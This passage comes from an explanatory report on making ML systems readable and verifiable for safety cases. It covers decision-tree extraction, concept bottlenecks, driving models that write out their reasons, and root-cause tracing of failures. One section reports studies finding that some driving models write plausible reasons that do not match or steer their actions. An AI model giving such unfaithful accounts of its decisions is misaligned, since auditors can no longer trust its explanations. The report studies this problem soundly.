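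The largest disagreement in the other direction was in a leaf where the tree gave every applicant a probability of 0.652. The EBM gave much lower probabilities to applicants with small incomes and loans slightly larger than the value of the house. An expert might well prefer the EBM here, because the reference tree was too crude. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger.

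In census data on income, the search led to a strange dip in an EBM's curve for capital losses, between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact of the data. A careful reader could have spotted it, but the search found it without anyone inspecting every curve. On both datasets, the maximum deviations for additive models were larger when the search included the neighbourhood of each test case than when it covered only the test cases.

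In a safety case, a small maximum deviation would support the goal that a new model's predictions never differ much from those of a trusted reference model. A separate goal would have to cover the safety of the reference model, and Wei and colleagues warn that a developer could choose one that hides the new model's faults. The method can also overstate the deviation if the certification set lets every input vary independently, because the set will then include impossible people, such as female husbands in the census data.

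Opaque models are harder to check in this way. For a random forest, Wei and colleagues could often calculate only upper and lower limits on the deviation within two hours. For neural networks, they found that existing tools compared the network with a constant and mostly covered small neighbourhoods around single inputs. A post-hoc explanation does not solve this problem. The network's deviation from the reference is at most its deviation from the explanation plus the explanation's deviation from the reference. The second part is easy to calculate if the explanation is a small tree. The first requires a guarantee that the explanation never differs from the network by more than a known amount, and Wei and colleagues knew of no method that provides one.

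### Turning a trained controller into a tree

Maximum deviation compares single decisions, but a controller makes many in a row. In the braking example, a car approaching at 15 m/s starts to brake 20 m from the obstacle at 0.8 of full force, and needs 20.1 m to stop. Its braking force is never more than 0.2 below the reference, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 1 m/s. A proof that a controller is safe therefore has to account for the motion from step to step.

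*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that produces decision trees simple enough for proofs about their behaviour. VIPER starts with a neural network that has learned to control a system by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward). It records the network's actions in many states and trains a tree to imitate them. The tree then controls the system, and its mistakes lead to states the network never visited. VIPER adds the actions the network would have taken in those states to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

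Some mistakes cost more than others, and VIPER samples each state *s* in proportion to what is at stake there:

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*V*(*s*) is the total reward that the network can expect from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward it can expect if it first takes action *a*. The difference between them is close to zero on an empty road, because one poor action is easy to correct, but large just in front of a wall. Weighting by this difference keeps the trees small. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together), while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

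In a simplified Pong where a single player keeps a ball in the air, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored perfectly in 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then gave the tree and the game's physics to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. They inspected the tree, found a region where its action was clearly poor, and added one node at the top to correct it. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired controller never loses as long as the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others.

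The other proofs were weaker. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the Atari game's physics, so they could prove only how far the inputs could shift in a given state before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. On a comparable network, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. In cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a tree with three nodes got a perfect score. The proof covered the first ten of 200 time steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

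### What has followed VIPER

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking ten steps is not enough. Its method starts with a box containing every possible starting state of the cart and pole. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action, calculates where the physics could take each piece, and repeats. The calculation rounds outwards, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. The paper checks six trees with nearly perfect scores, three of them made with VIPER. All six passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27.

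At least some of these alarms were real. One of the VIPER trees dropped the pole or left the track in 12 out of 100 million random starts. By the 3/*n* calculation, testers would have needed about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

König and colleagues also used the failures to improve the trees. They trained them further, with half of the starts taken from states that had led to failures. On a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, none of the original trees was provably successful from every start. After the extra training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably gets out within 200 steps, compared with 46 when the extra training used only ordinary starts. On cart-pole, the average proof grew from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, and most runs ended because the verifier ran out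 of memory. These tasks have only two and four state variables, and the proofs require exact knowledge of the physics, whereas driving in traffic involves many more variables and physics that is not known exactly.

Distilled trees sometimes perform worse than the networks they imitate. In *DiPRL* (2026), a VIPER tree scored 164 on a lunar landing task, while its network scored 283. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports the opposite on a version of the same task, where the tree scored 233 and a weaker network scored 149. On a simulated running robot, however, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. One reason trees can fall short is that the best small tree may need a different strategy from the best network, as *SPOT* (2025) points out. Several newer methods therefore train the tree directly on the task.

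A more serious problem arises when developers verify the tree but deploy the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the controllers of five to seven cooperating drones into trees that chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Their analysis of the trees put the risk of a collision at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But at this level of agreement, each drone would choose a different action from its tree about four times in a flight of 200 steps, and the analysis does not rule out that one of those differences causes a crash. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the original networks, and the results were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. The simulations are reasonable evidence that the networks are safe, but they are tests rather than formal verification. A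 team that deployed the trees could rely more directly on the verification, although that also uses estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

### The cost in accuracy

On tabular data, recent comparisons mostly support Rudin's view that readable models lose little accuracy, provided that the model is an EBM. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score). The EBM averaged 0.9188, slightly ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two popular opaque models that each add up many trees. The EBM's lead was wider on 16 synthetic datasets, so a developer with real data will probably see a tie. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found 0.8430 for an EBM and 0.8440 for the best opaque model,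 a difference well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took 19 minutes.

Opaque models sometimes outperform readable ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive model with smooth curves scored 0.900, so the opaque model ranked a negative case above a positive one in 8.3% of pairs and the additive model did so in 10%. That difference could matter in a screening programme. The result also depends on which opaque model is used for comparison. On the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), LightGBM has a chess-style rating of 1,206 with its default settings and 1,532 after tuning and combining several versions, so a readable model that only matches the default version has not matched the best available.

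Simpler models lose more predictive performance. In *XNNTab* (2025), a single decision tree did worse than XGBoost on all seven datasets, by 0.015 to 0.19 on a score with a maximum of 1. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were best at predicting quantities, and single trees were much worse. On yes-or-no questions, most of the methods had overlapping results. The study included no opaque models, so it helps a developer choose among readable models but does not measure how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

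The most accurate readable model is therefore rarely the easiest to read. An EBM with 40 curves and a dozen two-input terms takes much longer to review than a tree with eight leaves. The gap of almost 0.1 in the ventilator study was between a convolutional network and a logistic regression, which is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. An EBM might have narrowed it.

### When a tree is too large to read

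There is no agreed number of leaves at which a tree becomes unreadable, partly because people read trees for different purposes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish the effort of following one decision, which they approximate by running time, from the effort of reading the whole model, which they approximate by file size. To measure both, they distilled networks into about 40,000 smaller controllers and rewrote these as plain step-by-step programs. Trees ran faster than small neural networks, but a small network could have a smaller file than a tree. No human readers took part, so the study measured how much there is to read but not how well people understand it.

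The larger drone trees have about 4,201 leaves and a depth of 20, so an investigator can follow any single decision by answering at most 20 questions. At 30 seconds per leaf, a reviewer would need 35 hours to read one drone's tree and would hardly remember the first leaves by the end. The 31-node Pong tree has 16 leaves and would take eight minutes. A computer can check the larger drone trees, and they give a complete decision trace for every action, but they are too large to be white-box models.

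How easy a tree is to read depends on its features as well as its size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* notes that a large tree that tests familiar quantities may be easier to read than a small one that tests unfamiliar ones. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks 97.9% of the time when trained on features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, but only 78.2% of the time when trained on the drones' 14 raw sensor values. Other ways of preparing the data make features harder to understand. Suppose that engineers compress 40 sensor readings into a few weighted mixtures, and the tree learns to brake when mixture 3 exceeds 0.7. The rule is easy to follow, but nobody can say whether 0.7 is a sensible threshold, or which situations on the road would push the mixture above it. A tree that tested the brightness of individual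 pixels in a camera image would have the same problem.

Even a meaningful feature is only as reliable as the component that measures it. The braking tree needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, and in most cars part of that measurement comes from a neural network. If the network fails to detect the person under the umbrella, *d* might be 90 m, the distance to the next parked van. At 13 m/s, neither the tree nor the reference formula would then brake, so the maximum deviation would not reveal the error.

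## Can a neural network that interprets camera images be made partly readable?

Engineers can make a neural network that interprets camera images pass its findings through a layer of named quantities, or train it to write out reasons for its decisions. They can't replace the network with a tree or an additive model that takes the camera image directly as input.

### Why pixels defeat readable models

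A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 input values, and none of them means much alone. A bright pixel could belong to a road sign, a cloud or a white van. The useful information is in how pixels differ from their neighbours, and an additive model can't represent even the simplest difference. Take two neighbouring pixels that are each dark (0) or light (1), and call the pair an edge if they differ. Whatever curves the model has learned,

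[*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1)] + [*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0)] = [*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0)] + [*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1)]

The two edges on the left always have the same total score as the two plain patches on the right, so the model can't score both edges above both patches. A two-input term would fix this for one pair of pixels, but the image has more than a billion pairs. A tree can detect an edge by testing one pixel and then the other. But if the sign moves ten pixels to the left, the same tests check pixels of sky, so the tree needs new branches for every position, size and brightness.

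Convolutional networks can interpret camera images because they apply the same learned filters across the whole image and combine the results over successive layers. People cannot read those layers, but engineers can train one of them to represent named quantities.

### Named concepts in the middle

A concept bottleneck model splits the network in two. The first part, *g*, turns the image *x* into scores for concepts that people have chosen in advance, such as "triangular" or "red border". The second part, *f*, receives only these scores and predicts the label *y*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts, all from a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. Engineers can train them independently, with *f* learning from the true concepts. They can train *g* first and then train *f* on its predictions. Or they can train both at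 once by minimising a weighted sum:

loss = *L*_label( *f*(*g*(*x*)), *y* ) + λ · Σⱼ *L*_concept( *g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ )

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second, weighted by λ, penalises each concept score *g*ⱼ(*x*) that differs from the true value *c*ⱼ. If λ is 0, the network is an ordinary opaque one whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

A person can also correct a concept by hand. Suppose the model mistakes a roadworks sign for a yield sign, and its scores show that it missed the construction-site symbol. An engineer can set that concept to 1 and run *f* again. If the label changes to "roadworks", the missed symbol explains the mistake. Nobody can do this in a moving car, but it is useful for analysing failures afterwards, and in a clinic a doctor might have time to do it during a consultation. (The tissue map in the retinal system is a similar intermediate result, in the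 form of an image.)

### A safety case for a road-sign classifier

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case around a concept bottleneck model. Its example is a car that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadworks sign on a motorway, so the dangerous mistake is to miss a sign.

The aim is to narrow the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification they build it from. An ordinary sign classifier's specification is little more than a collection of labelled photographs. Test scores measure how often the network's output matches the labels, not which features it has learned to associate with a roadworks sign.

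The researchers described the 43 classes of German road sign in their dataset using 43 concepts, sorted into main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadworks sign is a white triangle with a red border and a construction-site symbol. The requirement to detect roadworks signs can then have four more specific requirements under it, each setting a minimum recall (the share of real cases that the model finds) for one concept. Aravantinos and Diehl had found that image recognition lacks low-level requirements of this kind. Road signs are an unusually easy case, because their designers started from a list of features. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also leave the minimum recall as an unspecified θ, so nobody can yet test whether the model meets it.

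Their GSN argument has the top goal that the classifier satisfies its safety requirements in the defined context. Of the five goals beneath it, the concepts mainly support four:

| Goal | Claim | What the concepts add |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | Developers have dealt with gaps in the specification | A description of each sign in words |
| G4 | The design is capable of meeting the requirements | A middle layer that engineers can inspect and constrain |
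| G5 | Tests demonstrate the required performance | Separate requirements and scores for each concept |
| G6 | The system detects and handles failures in use | Rules that flag implausible combinations, such as two shapes |

The fifth, G3, concerns the training and test data. Concept labels help a little here too, because engineers can use them to count how many images show each feature.

For the experiment, the researchers trained *g* first, rounded its scores to 0 or 1, and trained *f* on the rounded scores. Over 50 runs, the concept model classified 97.34% of the test images correctly on average, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network, so it made nearly three times as many mistakes. They also counted how often wrong concepts and wrong labels occurred together:

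| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Every wrong label came with a wrong concept, so an engineer who wants to fix these mistakes should start with *g*. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because each class has its own fixed set of concepts and *f* only has to learn a table with 43 rows. The 57 images in the top right show that an explanation can be wrong even when the label is right. In one of them, the model correctly recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit but detected a red border that the sign doesn't have.

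The best concept model misclassified one roadworks sign as a yield sign. It had detected the white background, red border and triangular shape but not the symbol. This is a much better starting point for an investigation than the wrong label alone. But the proposed runtime rules would not have caught the mistake, because they allow a sign to have no symbol, and a yield sign is also white, red and triangular. German yield signs point downwards and roadworks signs point upwards, but the list of concepts doesn't include orientation. If it did, a rule could flag a sign that points upwards and has no symbol, because that description matches neither type.

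A more basic weakness is that the researchers assigned concepts to classes of sign, not to individual photographs. A roadworks sign with a branch across its symbol still has the label "construction site". The network could therefore recognise the class by some other means and fill in the matching concepts. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that when concepts usually occur together, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned each one. They also acknowledge that *g* is still a black box and that concepts for pedestrians would be much harder to define. For the person under the umbrella, "visible head" might correctly be 0, and *f* would still have to decide whether to report a pedestrian.

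Another option is to extract the concepts from a trained network instead of writing them down first. Antonio De Santis, a graduate student at the Polytechnic University of Milan, told MIT News in March 2026 that his team's method uses better concepts and can make the model more accurate. But a safety engineer would still have to find out which concepts correspond to anything in the requirements.

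### Information hidden in the scores

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a concept's score carries information about more than that concept. Suppose the score for "triangular" is usually 0.91 for yield signs and 0.93 for roadworks signs. Both scores mean "triangular", but *f* can tell the signs apart by the second decimal place without using the symbol. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage doesn't make the model less accurate, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. It also interferes with correction by hand, because an engineer who replaces 0.93 with 1 deletes the hidden information and may make the label worse even though the concept is now right.

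*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures the leakage of concept *i* as

CTLᵢ = max( 0, *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ*, *y*)/*H*(*y*) )

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *I* is the amount by which a concept reduces it. The formula compares the model's score *c*ᵢ with the true value *c*ᵢ*. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck had an average leakage of 0.0523, so a typical score carried an extra 5% of the information needed to identify the label. Two more elaborate designs leaked about twice as much. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A safety case that cited a low leakage score would therefore also have to show that the model uses its concepts.

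*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two more direct tests. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. If the model still classifies well, the concept layer is passing on other information. The second test replaces the model's scores with the true concepts and checks whether accuracy drops. A popular design that learns its concepts without human labels leaked strongly because *f* read the class from the exact scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

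The simplest remedy is to round the scores, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues did, though they think this may have made their model less accurate. Rounding removes the second decimal place but may not remove all leakage, since a concept that is wrong in the same way for every sign of one class still helps to identify that class. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty for information that flows from the image into the concepts, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends some leakage, partly because a model restricted to its concepts can perform much worse. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy and the list of concepts is incomplete, but harder to accept in a safety case that presents the concepts as the reasons for a decision.

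### Concepts in a robotaxi

An earlier paper, *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, used a concept bottleneck to predict control commands from driving scenes. In September 2026, Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published CW-Net, a system they had tried in a real car, in *Nature*. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path. CW-Net converts the planner's internal values into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last stage of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that its driving performance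 differs from that of leading algorithms by less than 1%.

During the tests, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car stopped even after the researchers had removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The display identified the planner's error but not its cause.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time, and later analysis found that the planner's chosen path would have caused a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this arrangement of an untrusted model with a guard, and here it worked. But anyone judging the planner by the number of successful stops would have wrongly concluded that it could respond to the cyclist. A safety case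 that assumed two independent layers of protection would also have been wrong, because only the emergency system was protecting the cyclist. The safety driver became more cautious around cyclists after seeing the display. In larger online studies, CW-Net's explanations also made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the *Nature* paper, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. That would also be true if the bottleneck leaked, meaning that the concept values carried information their names don't describe. Training a concept layer to copy an existing planner rewards it for passing on whatever information the planner used, whether or not the concepts name it, so a safety case would need leakage tests before it could rely on Tomov's claim.

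### Driving models that write out their reasons

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take in camera images and text and produce a path for the car and a written explanation. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) claims that explanations from the company's Alpamayo 1.5 model improve safety auditing.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops two GSN patterns from a hazard analysis of SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in a simulator. It focuses on the new hazard of a passenger giving the car a dangerous order, such as telling it to reverse towards a pedestrian. One pattern is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Each divides its claim by situation, such as changing lanes or overtaking.

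Yu and colleagues list five functions of SimLingo, including commenting on the driving scene. Commentary can fit the scene perfectly without affecting the steering. They leave patterns for explainability to future work, so their safety case doesn't depend on the commentary being the real reason for an action. That is prudent given the evidence on other models.

### Do the written reasons affect the driving?

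Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same driving model with different information removed. They scored the planned paths out of 100 against recorded human driving:

| Version | Score over three seconds |
|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning, then plans | 92.56 |
| Plans without writing any reasoning | 92.58 |
| Reasoning replaced with a contradictory decision from another scene | 92.39 |
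| No reasoning and no camera images | 92.92 |
| Writes its reasoning, but has no data on speed, past motion or route | 54.56 |

The written reasoning and the camera images both made practically no difference. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a planner can do surprisingly well on recorded drives using only the car's own motion. Song and colleagues' result may therefore partly reflect a test that seldom requires the model to use the images. Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They mirrored the car's past motion from left to right and left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for one direction and planned a path in the other.

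Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning text of four trained models, a method that researchers also use on language models. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and measured effects relative to that of blanking the cameras. For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had on average about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16%, so these models needed some text but hardly used its content.

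Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%. Rewriting its decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, and moved the end of the path by 2.1 m. Two metres is more than half the width of a typical lane, so the text has some influence. However, the measurement doesn't show whether the car moved the way the new text described. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged, but tested this on only one scene.

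Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went the way their unedited text indicated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test used the side on which the path ended, so a bend in the road might account for some of the mismatches when the text described only a small nudge. AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, probably because both come from the same images and motion data, but the editing results show that the text barely influences the path. Agreement alone is therefore not a good reason for an auditor to trust AutoVLA's explanations.

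This outcome is unsurprising given how developers produce the training data. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the path a human driver had taken and asked it to explain the logic. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which extracts the manoeuvre from the recorded drive and then searches the scene for a reason that fits it. From such examples, a model can learn to write plausible reasons for a manoeuvre without learning to choose manoeuvres for those reasons.

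## How is a wrong decision traced back to its root cause?

People can nearly always think of a plausible reason for a wrong decision. To call that reason a root cause, engineers have to show that the system would have decided differently without it, and that removing it also prevents similar failures. This takes experiments, and the results are easier to interpret if the engineers work in a fixed order.

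### From the failure to the retest

To trace why the car failed to brake for a person under an umbrella, the engineers first reproduce the decision. They load the model version that was in the car, give it the stored camera frame, and check that the detector again scores "pedestrian" at 0.2. If the score is now 0.7, something differs between the laboratory and the car, perhaps the model version or the way the car compresses its images.

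Next, investigators locate the faulty component by correcting one intermediate result and running the rest of the system on it. If they add the missing person to the detector's list of objects and the planner brakes, the fault lies in the detector or its input. If the planner still does not brake, it has a separate fault that a better detector would not fix.

Then they change one suspected cause at a time. Suppose that editing the frame gives these scores:

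| Version of the frame | Score for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|
| Original, with umbrella and rain | 0.20 |
| Rain removed | 0.24 |
| Umbrella removed | 0.81 |
| Umbrella replaced by a parked van that hides as much of the person | 0.22 |

The detector misses people when something hides half of a person's body. The umbrella matters only because it does this, and the rain hardly matters. But changing one thing at a time can mislead. If the rain and the umbrella were each enough to make the detector miss someone, removing either one would leave the score low, and both would look harmless. When no single change makes a difference, the engineers have to try changing two things at once.

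The fourth step is to classify the cause, because each class needs a different remedy:

| Class | Possible cause in the umbrella case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirement left open whether half-hidden people count as pedestrians | Rewrite the requirement |
| Data | Labellers skipped half-hidden people | Correct the labels |
| Training | The labels were right, but training stopped too early | Change the training settings |
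| Deployment | The car compresses images more than the training set did | Match the two |
| Outside the ODD | The car was driving at night, though its ODD covers only daylight | Make the car detect that it has left its ODD |

A failure can have causes in several classes. The last step is to remove the suspected cause and retest with more than a replay of the original frame.

### Where the cause sits in the chain

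*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the chain of fault, error and failure to trained models. A cause such as a gap in the training data gives the model an *insufficiency*, for example a poor ability to recognise half-hidden people. Like a dormant fault, the insufficiency does no harm until an input with a *triggering condition*, here the umbrella, turns it into an error.

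The edited camera frames therefore show a triggering condition and give some evidence of an insufficiency, but they don't show the root cause. To find it, the engineers have to change part of how they built the model and retrain it.

Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories, and a traced failure can contribute to all of them. Engineers can measure the failure rate of the whole system. They can test for a particular insufficiency, for instance by counting how many half-hidden people the detector misses. They can add a check during operation, such as a comparison with radar, and measure how many of the remaining errors it catches. And they can change the design, for example by correcting the labels, and see whether the other measurements improve.

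One category is usually not enough by itself. Suppose half-hidden people make up 1% of the pedestrians in a test set and the detector misses half of them. Those misses add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so a team that watches only that rate could easily overlook the problem or think it had solved it. A radar check that catches 90% of the misses would make the car safer, but the cause would remain and the check would not catch the other 10%.

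Burton's analysis is most useful for causes in the data and in training. He leaves faults in the software and hardware that run the model to existing standards, and he doesn't work out the argument that the safety requirements are adequate. He does show how detailed such a requirement must be. For example, "Detect a pedestrian in the road" must be expanded to specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

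### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers found a famous error in medical machine learning because one of their models was readable. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana's account of the project, describes how a rule-based model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but nobody could read what it had learned.

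The researchers asked the doctors on the project, who regard asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, and possibly into intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The extra care worked so well that the patients with asthma died less often than the others. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

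The model showed the association, but doctors had to recognise that the rule was dangerous for this purpose and suggest a cause that was not part of the rule. Their explanation is convincing, but testing it decisively would require withholding the extra care from some asthma patients, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Researchers could at most check a weaker prediction, that asthma patients in the records had reached intensive care sooner and more often.

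The cause was a specification error, and the records themselves may have been entirely accurate. They measured deaths after treatment, whereas an admission decision depends on what would happen without treatment. More records of the same kind would only have strengthened the link the model had learned between asthma and a lower risk of death. Caruana (2022) considers a model of this kind good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the usual care, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

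Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, stress that people need to be able to edit a learned model as well as understand it. In a generalized additive model, asthma has its own term, so its effect is simple to edit. Suppose a patient's other terms total −2.2 and asthma contributes −0.4. The resulting log-odds of −2.6 correspond to a 6.9% predicted risk of death. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the predicted risk to 10%.

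But setting the asthma term to zero means that asthma makes no difference to the risk, which the doctors don't believe either. The right value is probably positive, and it has to come from medical knowledge because the records don't contain it. Correcting this term also doesn't remove the cause of the error, which may have affected other terms. According to Caruana, the readable model also scored a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway as lowering the risk, perhaps because these patients also got faster or more intensive care.

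Doctors can at least go through the readable model's other terms one by one. The neural network had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers might have been able to remove it. But they decided not to use the network on patients because, as Caruana explains, it might contain other bad patterns that the rules had missed.

### Sorting failures into groups

An opaque model has no terms that engineers can show a doctor, but they can look for what its failures have in common. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a method that automates part of this search. The researchers developed it with IEE, which makes sensing systems for cars, including one that works out where a driver is looking.

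HUDD starts with the test images that the network got wrong. For each image, it divides the network's output score backwards among the neurons of each layer, according to how much each neuron contributed. The result is a heat map of the network's internal activity. HUDD then measures the distance between every pair of heat maps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It does this for each layer and keeps the groups from the layer where they are tightest. Engineers look at a few images from each group and try to name what they share.

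The gaze network made 5,371 mistakes, and viewing five images per group meant viewing only about 1.5% of them. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In one group the drivers were looking straight ahead, which was not one of the network's eight possible answers. More training images could not have fixed this, so the engineers had to add "straight ahead" as a ninth answer.

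Fahmy and colleagues tested the groups on simulated images, for which they knew exact properties such as head angle and eye opening, so they did not have to rely on impressions. Before looking at the groups, they listed values of these properties that were likely to cause failures. A group passed if its images varied at least 50% less in one of these properties than the failures as a whole, and their average was close to a listed value. 13 of 15 groups passed for gaze direction, 15 of 17 for head position, and 8 of 14 for closed eyes. The two head-position groups that did not pass both contained faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. Teeth were not on the list, so the method can suggest causes that engineers haven't thought of.

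*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains how engineers use the groups in a safety analysis. They estimate how likely each situation is and how much harm it could do, and then choose countermeasures. At that point they have only a plausible cause. Visible teeth might cause the network's errors, or they might be common in a face model that the network handles poorly for another reason.

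HUDD then selects new images that resemble each group, engineers label them where necessary, and the network is retrained with them included. Across six networks, this raised accuracy by between 0.28 and 30.24 percentage points. These gains are not strong evidence on their own that the groups had captured the causes, because Fahmy and colleagues reached nearly the same accuracy by retraining on new images chosen without the groups, with the same labelling budget. The head-position network improved from 44.1% to 68.1% with HUDD and to 66.7% without it. Over all six networks, HUDD beat the best alternative by only 0.3 to 2.1 points.

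Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining on more images, whether or not they matched a suspected cause. The small lead may also be slightly overstated, because HUDD formed its groups from failures in the same test set that the researchers used to score the retrained networks. They measured accuracy over the whole set, which does not show whether the failures in any particular group went away.

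### Which training examples were responsible?

Another approach looks for the training examples behind a decision, as the researchers in the ventilator study did with influence functions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from statistics to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model:

influence(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

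Here *z* is a training example, *z*_test is the case under investigation, θ̂ stands for the trained parameters, and *L* is the loss, which measures the error. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) describes how the loss on the training example changes with the parameters. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how steeply that average rises as the parameters move away from θ̂. Together they give the shift in the parameters when *z* gets more weight in training, and the gradient for *z*_test converts that shift into a change in the test loss. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* examples changes the test loss by about −influence/*n*, so a positive influence means that the example increased the test loss.

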